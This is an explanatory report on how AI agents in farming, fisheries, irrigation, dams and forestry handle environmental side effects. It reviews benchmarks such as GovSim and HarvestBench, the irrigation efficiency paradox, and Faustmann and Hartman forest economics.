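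A model that picked at random would avoid harming animals 65% of the time, and none of the ten models tested did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19%. These scores don't show that the models prefer cruelty, because the researchers wrote each harmful option to be the closest match to the request, so a model that simply matched words would also score below 65%. The researchers have no figures yet for human travel agents, who might also book harmful options such as a bullfight.

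When the researchers presented the models as agents of an ethical travel company that cares about people, animals and places, the share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average of 48. Inspect Evals' *TAC Evaluation Report* (2026) describes an earlier run that instead added one sentence asking the model to consider the welfare of all sentient beings. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 33% to 81%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose only from 31% to 35%.

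Models that do well on one test do not necessarily do well on the other. The HarvestBench paper reports that, of four models tested on both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on TAC and worst on HarvestBench. Noticing a harm and giving something up to avoid an obvious one seem to be different abilities, and an agent managing land would need both.

In TAC, models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to do better on activities where animal welfare makes up a larger share of the public discussion. This link is tentative because it rests on only thirteen scenarios. If it holds for ecosystems, a model might protect a famous rainforest but overlook a local bog that few people have written about.

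### What developers tell their models

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and parts of these apply to side effects. One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent serious harm to "users or others". The rules that no customer can override are mostly prohibitions, including on catastrophic risks, direct physical harm to people and breaking the law. These can protect nature indirectly. For example, a farm agent would have to obey a legal limit on nitrate or a ban on killing a protected species even if the farmer's instructions ignored it. Where the law permits the damage, the agent has to rely on broader guidance, such as the October 2025 version's instruction to take extra care with actions whose side effects are hard to reverse. Its examples are sending an email and deleting a file, but the description also fits draining a wetland.

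In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a separate explanation of the document, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". HarvestBench tests roughly this. GPT-5.6 Terra, which the researchers ran nine months after the October version, drove over every animal it met when the instructions left out morality. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

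Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares the AI model Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. When a client's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties or society, Claude is supposed to do what is most beneficial. The document generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone explicitly requested. If a farmer asks for corn and the tractor's chosen route would kill a pig, the farmer did not request that harm, so the higher standard would apply to the route if the pig counts as a third party. It is less clear that a river has wellbeing, but the people who drink from it or fish in it are third parties either way.

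As Brazilek and colleagues point out in the travel study, the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risk to non-human welfare as a systemic risk. The code does not require any particular test for it.

### Five agents and one lake

HarvestBench counts individual animals, but people who manage a fishery usually count the stock, meaning all the fish in the water. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to see whether language models can share a stock without using it up. Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The fish left in the lake double by the next month, up to the limit of 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts twelve months. If S is the stock at the start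 of a month and H is the total catch, then

next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (S − H))

A full lake can sustain a catch of 50 tons a month. Taking 50 leaves 50, which double to 100. Each agent can therefore catch 10 tons every month, or 120 tons in a year. If each agent takes 11 tons instead, the lake lasts four months:

| Month | Stock (tons) | Total catch | Left in the lake | Stock next month |
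|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 39 tons. Catching 5 tons too many in the first month leaves the lake 10 tons short in the second, and the shortfall more than doubles every month after that because the agents do not reduce their catch.

An agent can still gain by taking the eleventh ton. Suppose one agent takes 11 tons and the other four take 10. The lake then starts the next month at 98 tons, and to refill it the group has to catch 2 tons less than usual. If they share the cut equally, each agent gives up 0.4 tons, which leaves the greedy agent 0.6 tons ahead. If all five take 11 tons and then share the cut, each gains 1 ton and then gives up 2.

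Each agent here has a stake in the fish because its future catches depend on them, whereas the reward in the fertiliser case left out the stream entirely. The fish stock declines because most of the harm from taking an extra ton falls on the other agents. Looking further ahead does not remove this problem. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a later study that uses GovSim, instructs each agent to maximise its own long-run harvest. In the example, an agent with exactly that goal would still harvest more overall by taking the extra ton.

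The temptation also grows with the size of the group. If the lake grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, an agent that takes an extra ton has 2/N tons less to catch the next month. With 200 agents, that is 0.01 tons.

Agents that learn by trial and error do fall into this trap. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, trained simple learners, not language models, on the same lake. Five learners rewarded for their own catch emptied it in the first month and got 20 tons each. In one setting, rewarding each learner for the group's average catch made the lake last all year, with an average catch of 113 tons, although the learners divided it unequally. With 200 learners and the same settings, the lake collapsed in the first month.

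The researchers' own method makes each learner estimate how good a catch would be if everyone chose it. This kept the lake full at the start of every month and gave each of 200 agents the ideal catch of 120 tons. But all the agents must use the method and try out the same catches at the same time during training. It also has no defence against an agent that refuses to cooperate.

Language models had mixed results at first. Piatti and colleagues tested them in 2024 on a fishery, a pasture and a river shared by polluting factories. The best model kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs, while many of the others used it up in the first month. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined, the best model's success rate fell to 33%. Agents did considerably better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

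GovSim's lake recovers much faster than most real fisheries could. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a variant with a capacity of 3,000 fish has slower growth:

growth per round = 0.3 × P × (1 − P/3,000)

where P is the number of fish left after the catch. Growth is highest when P is 1,500, at 225 fish. The most that agents can take indefinitely is therefore 7.5% of the lake's capacity per round, compared with 50% in GovSim. Without any fishing, a GovSim lake that has fallen to 30% of capacity is full again after two months. The slower lake needs about ten rounds just to get back to 90%, so a mistake costs the agents much more.

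In both versions, fish count only as catch. GovSim would score it as a complete success if the agents removed half the lake's fish every month for a year. In a real lake, that harvest might leave herons, otters and larger fish hungry. A sustainable catch protects the fishers' income, but it protects the rest of the ecosystem only as far as the remaining fish meet its needs.

### Agents that write their own rules

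People who share a fishery often agree on limits, and Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let AI agents do the same. Five agents share the GovSim lake, and each needs 7 tons of fish a month to stay in the game. They can propose laws written as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority votes for them. A run succeeds if it lasts twelve months and no agent starves.

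With a full-sized lake, which can supply 50 tons a month against a need of 35, the success rate rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only 40 runs of each kind and the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Catch limits were the most common proposals across all settings, and about a third of them passed.

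Laws barely helped when the lake shrank. In the harshest setting, its capacity fell to 56 tons, which could sustain a catch of only 28 tons. The success rate was zero without laws and 2.5% with them. No catch limit can solve this, because a limit low enough to save the fish leaves the agents short of food. Some agents proposed expelling a member to reduce demand, but the group usually rejected these laws. In a controlled comparison, agents approved the same expulsion law 8% of the time when a preview named the agent that would be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion lay in the future.

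A shared reserve of 100 tons raised success in the harshest setting to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs. So when people or agents depend on a stock that can't support them, protecting it may require both a limit on what they take and another source of income.

### Hundreds of agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. Three models wrote fixed strategies as code, some under instructions to be selfish and others under instructions to serve the group. The agents then played several games, including one with a shared resource such as a forest. In each round of that game, an agent takes either a smaller amount or twice that amount. If everyone takes the larger amount from a full stock, nothing is left.

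Large groups can succeed. When every agent followed a group-minded strategy, the strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every group size. Those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 their total was only halfway between the worst and best possible.

The results got much worse when simulated users could copy each other. The researchers gave each of 512 users an assistant and let them switch to the model and instructions of someone who was earning more. The shared-resource game settled at 91% on the scale from worst to best in groups of four, but at 15% in groups of 64, where only 19% of users still had group-minded assistants. In a small group, agents that all hold back can earn so much that others copy them. A large group is more likely to include selfish agents, which take more from the same stock and attract imitators.

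These agents could not talk, punish each other or make rules, so the result is best read as what happens without institutions. It is still relevant to farming, because if growers choose irrigation agents by comparing profits with their neighbours, the agents that take the most water may spread even though no grower wants the river to run dry.

### A tax or a kinder prompt

GovSim gives all agents equal access to the stock, but on a river the farms upstream get the water first. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies an extreme version of unequal access, where one agent may seize everything left in the pool. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) models a more familiar case, the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia. In the model, nine farming households take water along the river and can also fish in the lake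 at its end. The fish depend on enough water reaching the lake in May.

The researchers calculated what households would do if each cared only about its own income. The three farthest upstream got richer, while within about ten years the other six were in debt. Too little water reached the lake to keep up the adult fish population. The researchers then subtracted a tax from each household's payoff. For an upstream farm that irrigates u fields and its downstream neighbour that irrigates d, the upstream farm pays

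tax = τ × (u + d) × u

where τ sets the strength of the tax. Each extra field costs more when the two farms already irrigate a lot. With τ at 0.25, all nine households were still both farming and fishing after 100 years, and even the poorest had more money than the richest had without the tax.

The researchers also let language models choose how much to irrigate, with prompts that made them selfish, balanced or altruistic. The less selfish prompts usually reduced the worst debts, but with every prompt at least one household was still in debt after 100 years. Comparing these results with the taxed version is not entirely fair, because a conventional program found the best strategies for that version, while the language models had to work out their own. But the same program's strategies also ruined the downstream farms when there was no tax, so the tax did make a difference. The tax formula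 has no term for fish, which survived in the simulation because farms that irrigated fewer fields left more water for the lake.

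## Irrigation that saves water on the farm and takes it from the river

Governments often subsidise equipment that wastes less water, rather than tax irrigation, so that farmers can keep all their fields. Some of this equipment waters a single field, like the controller that Liu and colleagues tested on past records, and some runs the channels of a whole district.

### A channel that runs itself

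The utility Goulburn-Murray Water supplies farms in northern Victoria, Australia, through open channels that run downhill from storage. Staff used to set the gates by hand, and water that no farm took spilled out at the far end of the channel. Engineers call this spill an outfall. The utility has since automated its main channels, and the district uses Total Channel Control, a system the company Rubicon developed with the University of Melbourne. According to the University of Melbourne's *Irrigation network automation improves efficiency and water productivity*, automation has cut the wait for ordered water from weeks to hours.

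*Total Channel Control*, by Mareels, Ooi and colleagues, describes the system. Gates divide the channel into a chain of pools, and sensors measure the water level in each. A farmer's order goes by radio to a central computer, which checks whether the channel can carry the extra water and, if it can't, offers another time. Each gate then lets through the water that farms on the next pool have ordered, plus whatever the gate below is passing on. If the level at the far end of the pool drifts from its target, for example because a bank leaks, the gate adjusts its flow.

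The designers judge the system by how steady it keeps the water levels, how promptly it meets orders and how little water leaves the end of the channel. It uses conventional control engineering rather than trial-and-error learning, but like a fertiliser agent it pursues a goal that people wrote down, and under that goal any water that flows out of the channel's end counts as waste.

In the designers' nine-day simulation of a channel with three pools, 22% of the water ran out of the end of the channel under the best manual settings, and none did under automation. With eight pools, 10% ran out under the manual settings. These figures leave out seepage, leakage and evaporation, and two of the four designers worked for Rubicon.

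Better evidence comes from an annual audit for the state government. Sitprasert and Bridge (2022), in *2021-22 Irrigation Modernisation Water Recovery*, checked the savings that the utility had calculated from its own gate, meter and construction records. The total for the 2021–22 season was 197,107 megalitres (a megalitre is a million litres), from five kinds of work:

| Change to the network | Water saved (megalitres) |
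|---|---|
| New meters and outlets | 70,722 |
| Channels removed | 62,204 |
| Automated gates | 24,845 |
| Leaky channels repaired | 24,160 |
| Outlets removed | 15,176 |

Spills from the ends of the channels fell by 89%, from 59,663 megalitres in 2004–05 to 6,295 in 2021–22. Automation doesn't account for all of the drop, because farms took only about half as much water in the later season, and channels that carry less tend to spill less. The official method adjusts for this and puts the saving from automation at 26,619 megalitres before deductions, about half of the drop. The saving is negative in the Pyramid Hill area, where spills fell by only a fifth while deliveries halved.

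New meters and outlets saved far more than the gates did. The old meters recorded about 8% too little on average, so part of this saving is water that farmers had been receiving but that wasn't counted against their entitlements.

Some of the spills had been feeding wetlands and rivers. At thirteen of these sites, the utility has to deduct "mitigating flows" from its savings. The deductions came to 1,774 megalitres, about 7% of what automation saved. At twelve sites, the deduction is a percentage of that year's spill, such as 100% at Lake Meran and 33% at Lake Leaghur. At the thirteenth, Pig Swamp, it is a fixed 170 megalitres. The fixed amount looks safer for the wetland, because a percentage deduction falls to zero once a better controller stops the spill.

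The project's planners intended to give about 65% of the long-term water savings to the environment and the rest to irrigators and Melbourne's water companies. Whether rivers gain that much depends on where the lost water used to go.

### Where the lost water goes

Pérez-Blanco, Loch and Ward (2021), in *Agricultural water saving through technologies*, trace irrigation water to four destinations. Crops take some of it up and release it as vapour. Some evaporates from wet soil or passes through weeds. Some runs off or seeps into a stream or aquifer that supplies someone else, and the rest drains somewhere nobody can use it, such as the sea. The water that returns to streams and aquifers is still available to other farms and to wildlife, though a farmer may regard everything the crop doesn't use as lost.

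This is the basis of what Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency*, call a paradox: more efficient irrigation rarely leaves more water for others. Suppose a farm takes 100 units of water from a river. Its crops consume 60, and the other 40 find their way back. The farm then installs an agent that delivers water when and where the roots can use it:

| | Before | After |
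|---|---|---|
| Taken from the river | 100 | 90 |
| Consumed by crops | 60 | 80 |
| Returned to the river | 40 | 10 |
| Net loss to the river | 60 | 80 |

The farm can truthfully report a 10% saving because its pump meter measures only the water the farm takes, but the river loses 20 units more than before.

Crops consume more because efficiency makes irrigation more profitable. When more of the water reaches the roots, a farmer can irrigate extra land, switch to a thirstier crop or fully water a crop that used to get too little. Return flow is an attribute the agent's objective leaves out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, so an agent that maximises the harvest from a limited supply has a strong incentive to reduce it. Liu and colleagues' tests also measured the saving in water applied, which is a poor guide to how much a river would gain.

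Pérez-Blanco and colleagues reviewed 230 case studies of modern irrigation, including sprinklers, drip systems and lined or piped channels. In 70.4% of them, the new equipment reduced the water available elsewhere. It saved water in 11.2%, and in the rest the effect was insignificant or unclear. Few of these systems involved AI, but the same water balance applies when an AI agent controls the irrigation.

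Few researchers have measured the effect all the way from the farm to the river. *The irrigation efficiency trap* (Morrisett, Van Kirk and colleagues, 2023) does so for the Henrys Fork in Idaho, where farmers replaced flood irrigation with sprinklers to improve their finances. Farmers diverted 311 million cubic metres (23%) less water a year in 2001–2022 than in 1978–2000, but return flow fell by 299 million, so only about 4% of the apparent saving stayed in the river. Sprinklers may not be the only cause of the drop in return flow, because groundwater pumping across southern Idaho has also depleted the aquifer that feeds the river.

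Unlike the river in the example, the Henrys Fork did not lose water overall, and its farmers had no new land to irrigate. The result can be worse where farmers can irrigate more land. *Does water-saving irrigation truly conserve water?* found that irrigation in an oasis in north-west China fell by about 1,013 cubic metres per hectare over 20 years. Farmers responded by irrigating more land, and the region as a whole consumed more water.

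*Cultivating climate resilience in California agriculture* reports that the area under drip irrigation in California has grown about tenfold since the 1980s, while many farmers have switched from annual crops to trees and vines. A farmer can leave a tomato field unplanted in a drought, but an orchard may die without water. The switch therefore makes it harder to leave water in the river in the years when fish need it most.

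The damage may also not show up in annual totals. Return flow often seeps back slowly, so it can keep a stream running in the dry season and cool it in summer. If the stream gets the same volume in spring instead, it may be worse for fish.

### When the saving is real

In the example, all the water that the crops didn't use returned to the river. Suppose instead that only a share r of it does, and the rest drains to a salty lake. The river's net loss is then 100 − 40r before the agent arrives and 90 − 10r afterwards, so

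extra loss to the river = 30r − 10

If r is 1, the river loses 20 more units, as before. If r is one third, it neither gains nor loses. If r is zero, the farm's 10% saving leaves 10 more units in the river. An irrigation agent near the coast, where unused water runs straight into the sea, may therefore help a river while an identical agent upstream harms it.

Reducing evaporation also saves water. A modern sprinkler that releases water close to the soil loses less to wind and to evaporation from wet leaves, and Pérez-Blanco and colleagues put the saving at about 20% with no loss of crop. The river gains only if the farmer takes 20% less water, rather than using the saved water on another field.

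Australians have argued for years about how large r is in the Murray–Darling Basin, which includes the Goulburn-Murray district. By 2019 the federal government had spent about A$3.5 billion on more efficient irrigation there, in return for part of the water saved. Williams and Grafton (2019), in *Missing in action*, calculated the effect on the rivers as

change in river flow = S × (V × U − F)

S is the total saving, about 1,400 gigalitres a year (a gigalitre is a thousand megalitres). V is the share of the saving that irrigators hand over as entitlement, assumed to be a half. U is the share of that entitlement that irrigators would have used, between 0.8 and 1. F is the share of the saving that comes out of return flows.

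The rivers gain 700 gigalitres a year if F is 0 and U is 1, and lose 840 if F is 1 and U is 0.8. Williams and Grafton got values of F from about 0.1 to 0.77 from published water balances for the basin. With U at 0.8, the rivers gain 70 gigalitres a year if F is 0.35 and lose about 520 if F is 0.77.

A much more optimistic independent assessment for the basin's authority estimated that return flows would fall by only 16% of the water recovered. The disagreement is mostly about groundwater. The assessment used models in which much of the seepage under farms doesn't reach a river within the period that matters, while the most pessimistic estimates assume that each litre of lost seepage is a litre lost to the river. Settling this takes measurements of the groundwater between the farms and the rivers, rather than better control of the gates or more accurate farm meters.

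Less return flow can be good for a river. Water that drains from fields carries salt and nitrate, and in the 1980s salty drainage was such a problem in the Murray that governments encouraged efficient irrigation to reduce it. A farm that takes less water also leaves more in the stretch of river between its pump and the point where the return flow would have come back. But a designer shouldn't count these benefits as extra water for the wetlands downstream.

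Improving irrigation efficiency can first raise total water use and then lower it. Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Modeling Irrigation Efficiency Paradox From Farmers' Behaviors*, simulated farmers' decisions in an irrigation district in Ningxia, China. Water use rose until efficiency reached 0.60 and then fell. Without a legal limit on land use, it kept rising until efficiency reached 0.80. Limits on land therefore matter as well as limits on water, and an improvement that saves water in an efficient district may increase water use in an inefficient one.

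### Capping what crops consume

Grafton and colleagues recommend a cap on extractions and accounts that track where the water goes. The Goulburn-Murray ordering system already rejects orders that exceed a farmer's entitlement. But this kind of cap limits how much a farm takes. The farm in the example took less, so a limit of 90 units would have allowed all of the river's extra loss.

A cap on consumption would have prevented it. If the crops may consume no more than 60 units, the same efficient system needs to take only 67.5 units and returns 7.5. The farm's saving rises to 32.5%, and the river's net loss stays at 60. To leave the river with more water than before, the cap has to be below 60. If the crop was using all 60 units productively, a lower cap will probably shrink the harvest, so someone has to decide whether the extra water in the river is worth the lost crop.

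Consumption is harder to measure than extraction because no meter records the vapour that leaves a field. Satellites can help estimate it. Many irrigation agents also have to estimate how much water the crop uses each day to decide when to irrigate, so they could report consumption along with the water applied. That estimate should go to someone other than the farmer, who has a financial reason to prefer the pump reading.

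The freed water also needs a legal owner, or the next farm downstream may take it. Lankford and McCartney (2024), in *Managing the irrigation efficiency paradox to “free” water for the environment*, propose a framework that starts with what the crop needs and follows the water through the field and the irrigation system to the withdrawal. It tracks the freed water so that a manager can allocate it to nature. For places like the Henrys Fork, Morrisett and colleagues instead discuss deliberately putting water into the aquifer to replace the return flow that leaky canals used to provide.

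People still disagree about how much of the Murray–Darling Basin's water the environment should get. In a submission to the 2026 review of the basin's plan, the UNSW Centre for Ecosystem Science (2026) said six of the review's 11 issues concern water for the environment and the consequences of too little flow.

### Dams and the timing of water

An environmental flow is the amount and timing of water that a river's ecosystem needs. It typically includes a low flow that keeps the bed wet in dry months, and floods that clean the gravel, prompt fish to spawn and fill the wetlands beside the river. A yearly allocation is not enough to keep a river healthy because it doesn't set when the water flows. *Irrigation efficiency and water conservation* (Ruffing and Freed, 2026) uses changes in the flow regime to work out how an irrigation project will affect a river's ecology, and the same reasoning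 applies to dams.

Some hydropower schemes take water out of a river altogether, as at the headwaters of New Zealand's Whanganui. Others leave the yearly total almost unchanged but release the water when electricity is expensive. The river below can then rise and fall within hours. Rising water washes away insects and young fish. When it drops, fish get stranded in pools on the gravel, and insect eggs laid near the waterline dry out.

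An agent that maximises revenue will produce such swings without any instruction to do so. Suppose 24 units of water flow into a reservoir each day and the dam must release the same amount. Each unit generates a megawatt-hour, and the turbines can pass at most 4 units an hour. Electricity sells for $60 during six evening hours and $20 at other times. These are the best schedules with and without a limit on how fast the flow may change, along with a steady release for comparison:

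| Objective | Highest release per hour | Hours with no release | Daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | 4.0 | 18 | $1,440 |
| Revenue, with a change of at most 0.5 units from one hour to the next | 3.2 | 10 | $1,131 |
| Steady release | 1.0 | 0 | $720 |

All three schedules send 24 units downstream each day, so an ecological term that counted only daily volume would score them equally, even though the revenue-only agent releases no water for 18 hours a day. Limiting the hourly change reduces revenue by about 21% and gives fish more time to move as the water falls. It still leaves ten hours with no release, so the objective also needs a penalty for low flow or a minimum flow.

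On a real river, nobody knows exactly how the fish will respond to each schedule. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to learn this at a hydropower dam on the Tallapoosa River in the south-eastern United States. For nearly a decade, the US Geological Survey monitored the river below the dam each year and used the results to update a model of how its ecology responded to the flow, which then helped managers choose the next flow regime. Learning from the results of earlier decisions in this way is called adaptive management.

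The dam's operators had to consider the river's many species, power revenue, boating and fishing, and water temperature. The formal model reduced all of this to three possible states of the river and four possible flow regimes to make the calculation manageable. The best way to run the dam was still controversial when Chapman and colleagues wrote.

They suggest that reinforcement learning could consider far more states and release patterns, because an agent can practise millions of times on a simulated river, but they give no results from a dam run by an agent. Automated irrigation channels, by contrast, have been in routine use for years.

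The proposal also faces a harder prediction problem than the fertiliser agents did. A river simulator has to predict how fish and insects will respond to releases that no operator has ever tried, using observations that are noisy and often arrive years late. The fertiliser agents relied on a crop simulator to predict yield, which counted towards their reward and which growers can check at harvest. Chapman and colleagues identify predicting the effects of untried releases as a key challenge when an agent learns from historical records. If the dam has always released water in evening surges, its records contain little evidence of how a steadier river would affect the fish. Managers may therefore have to try some gentler releases on the real river, and give up some revenue, before an agent can learn how those releases affect wildlife.

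## When to fell a forest

A dam operator can follow a harmful release with a gentler one the next day, but a forester who fells a 90-year-old stand (a patch of similar trees managed as one unit) has to wait 90 years for another. Large forest owners therefore use software to plan about a century ahead. *The multi-faceted Swedish Heureka forest decision support system* (Lämås, Sängstuvall and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that owners use to plan more than half of Sweden's productive forest.

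### From a century's plan to a felled tree

Heureka starts with data on each stand, such as the species, age and size of its trees. It generates many programmes for the stand, each a sequence of planting, thinning and felling, and projects how the trees would grow under each one. A solver then picks the combination of programmes that best meets the user's objective within the user's constraints. The software can project deadwood, carbon and habitat as well as timber, so an owner could tell it to maximise the area of old forest.

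Ulvdal, Öhman and colleagues (2022), in *Handling uncertainties in forest information*, interviewed representatives of six companies that own about 30% of Sweden's productive forest. All six use the forest planning software Heureka to maximise net present value, which is future income minus costs, with each sum reduced to account for the interest that money could earn in the meantime. At 3% interest, $100 due in 90 years counts as $7 today.

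Ecological limits enter forest planning as constraints. In *The role of uncertain forest data in a hierarchical forest planning setting* (2025), Ulvdal, Öhman and colleagues modelled a company's planning and ran the model on a real holding of about 24,000 hectares. The plan had to leave 10% of every stand unmanaged, clear-cut no more than Swedish law allows, and follow rules based on the standard of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. One of these rules required at least 2% of the holding to be forest older than 140 years.

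However, the plan could break the old-forest rule by accepting a penalty. Each hectare of old forest below the required amount took 1,000 Swedish kronor off the score in every five-year period, and the same penalty applied to felling a hectare below the legal age. The researchers chose this figure by judgement after some initial tests. At their price for wood, it equals two cubic metres of timber, or less than 40 over the whole century. A mature hectare holds far more than that, so a solver could raise the score by felling the old forest and accepting the penalty. The paper was about errors in forest data, and companies don't have to use these penalties. But anyone who reads "2% old forest" in a list of constraints should check the penalty for breaking it.

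Researchers have also tried a stricter limit. They used the planning tool *MultiOptForest* to model Finland's bioeconomy policy, maximising the harvest without letting biodiversity indicators decline.

People can override the plan at several points. A Swedish company's board or top management sets the harvest level. Regional planners then choose the stands, mostly by hand, and often change or ignore the optimiser's suggestions. A company representative told Ulvdal and colleagues that an optimising tool "tends to optimize only the thing you ask for". Before felling, a planner visits the site, looks for valuable trees and cultural remains, and marks what the machines must leave. Companies take this visit seriously because mistakes can breach the law or their certification. Responsibility then passes to a production department, which aims to keep costs down.

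The driver of the harvester, the machine that cuts and trims the trees, usually decides which ones to take in a thinning. Pohjala (2026), in *Analysing the human–machine–forest interaction in cut‑to‑length harvesters*, tested an assistant that maps the surrounding trees by laser and shows the driver how heavily the stand has been thinned. The assistant raised productivity by 1.0–1.2%. Finnish inspectors found that 9% of the thinnings they checked, mostly from 2022 and 2023, broke the Forest Act, and that the most serious problem over the years had been cutting too many trees. An assistant that tracks density could help prevent overcutting, but the trial couldn't show much improvement because nearly all plots met the recommendations with or without it.

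Tree density is also a poor measure of habitat. The National Land Survey of Finland has been testing scanners on forest machines that might one day detect old aspens, decayed trees, streams and the buffer strips of trees left beside them. Forest.fi's *AI shows forestry operators best routes in forest* reports that University of Helsinki researchers are developing software that steers harvesters away from soft ground. The forest company Metsä Group offers private owners a map of nature values, but according to forest.fi's *Artificial intelligence reshapes private forestry*, automated advice on when to fell is only now approaching practical use.

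### Faustmann's rule for timber

The calculation in these plans dates from 1849, when the German forester Martin Faustmann worked out how to value forest land. His method compares the gain from another year of timber growth with the cost of delaying income from this crop and from every later crop on the same land (Ben Abdallah and Lasserre, 2016).

Suppose that a stand sells for B when its owner fells it at age T, that the trees grow back without replanting costs, and that the interest rate is r. The owner receives B after T years, again after 2T years, and so on forever. Discounting these payments and adding them up gives the value of the bare land today:

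value = B / ((1 + r)^T − 1)

*Impact of storm risk on Faustmann rotation* (2013) gives the same formula for continuously compounded interest, with the cost of regeneration subtracted from B.

In an invented example, a hectare's timber is worth $7,000 at age 40 and $19,000 at age 90, and interest is 3%. Felling every 40 years makes the land worth $3,095, compared with $1,429 for felling every 90 years. An agent that counts only timber would therefore fell at 40, even though the later crop sells for almost three times as much. Between the two ages, the timber gains value at only 2% a year, less than money earns elsewhere, and waiting delays the next crop by 50 years.

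### Hartman's standing trees

*The harvesting decision when a standing forest has value* (Hartman, 1976) added the benefits a forest provides while it stands, such as recreation or habitat, to the value of its timber. Suppose the hectare provides no such benefits until its trees are 60 years old, and then provides habitat worth h dollars a year for as long as they stand. If the trees are felled at 40, the hectare never provides habitat. If they are felled every 90 years, it provides habitat for the last 30 years of each cycle, which adds about 3.58h to the value of the land today. Never felling them gives up all the timber but adds about 5.66h.

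| Habitat value, h ($ a year) | Fell at 40 ($) | Fell at 90 ($) | Never fell ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,095 | 1,429 | 0 |
| 300 | **3,095** | 2,502 | 1,697 |
| 600 | 3,095 | **3,575** | 3,395 |
| 700 | 3,095 | 3,932 | **3,960** |

The best choice changes from felling every 40 years to felling every 90 years when the habitat's value, h, passes about $466 a year, and to never felling at about $687. If one ecologist values the habitat at $600 a year and another at $700, an agent will clear-cut the hectare every 90 years using the first estimate and never fell it using the second.

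At $700 the two policies differ by only $28, less than 1% of the value of the land. Picking the wrong one would barely lower the agent's score, but felling the trees would destroy the home of an owl that nests in old trees. When the policies are this close, the agent should report that their ranking depends on an uncertain estimate and leave the trees standing while someone checks that estimate. The owner can still fell them later, but restoring the habitat would take at least 60 years.

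The interest rate matters just as much. At 2%, the best felling age is 90 years instead of 40 if the habitat value is $300, and at $600 it is best never to fell. A finance department that picks the rate therefore helps decide how much old forest survives, perhaps without knowing it.

Similar reversals occur in real forests. In *How Often Should Native Forests be Logged*, Hartley studied the Eden district of Australia. He found that the best interval between fellings was 25 years if only timber counted, but that the best policy was never to log pristine old growth once he included the forest's other uses.

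The example values each hectare separately, but the last old stand in a district may be worth much more to wildlife than one of fifty such stands. Per-hectare prices for whole landscapes have the same weakness. A court can also decide the matter regardless of these values, as Ecuador's did when it upheld the rights of the Los Cedros forest against mining.

### What learning agents do with a price on deadwood

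Faustmann's formula assumes that the owner clear-cuts at a fixed age. Owners can also thin the stand several times, or they can remove only the big trees and never clear-cut, which foresters call continuous cover. Reinforcement learning can search all these options at once, using a growth model to simulate the forest. *Reinforcement Learning in Optimizing Forest Management* (Malo, Tahvonen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the risk of natural disasters affects the best plan much as a higher interest rate does. In the paper's model, this risk tended to shift the plan from clear-cutting to continuous cover.

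*Assessing economic benefits and costs of carbon sinks in boreal rotation forestry* (Parkatti, Suominen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Scots pine with a price on carbon dioxide. At 1% interest, raising the price from zero to €100 a tonne increased the forest's discounted carbon uptake by 83%. Once the price was high enough, the agent stopped thinning, and it clear-cut later as the price rose further.

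The closest test of a biodiversity term is a master's thesis, Gnista (2024), in *Economic optimization of boreal Norway spruce forest management with coarse woody debris*. Deadwood is a good thing to test because about 500 rare or endangered species in Finland's forests depend on it, and managed forests have too little. Every five years, the agent decides whether to thin a simulated spruce stand, clear-cut it or leave it alone. Its reward is the discounted income from timber plus a payment for either carbon or deadwood. The deadwood payment works like a deposit that the owner receives when a tree dies and gradually pays back as it rots. These are some of the results at 1% interest:

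| Payment added to timber income | Best felling plan | Deadwood (m³ per hectare) | Value of timber (€ per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Partial felling every 30 years | 14.4 | 19,590 |
| Deadwood, €300 per m³ | Thinning, clear-cut every 130 years | 31.2 | 18,131 |
| Deadwood, €400 per m³ | Thinning, clear-cut every 130 years | 42.2 | 16,036 |
| Deadwood, €440 per m³ | Clear-cut every 230 years | 126.9 | 1,560 |
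| Carbon, €40 per tonne of CO₂ | Partial felling every 25 years | 23.1 | 17,662 |
| Carbon, €100 per tonne of CO₂ | Partial felling every 30 years | 37.6 | 11,162 |

The first increases in deadwood cost little. Deadwood more than doubles for a 7% loss of timber value and almost triples for an 18% loss. Raising the price by 10%, from €400 to €440, then triples the deadwood again and eliminates most of the timber's value.

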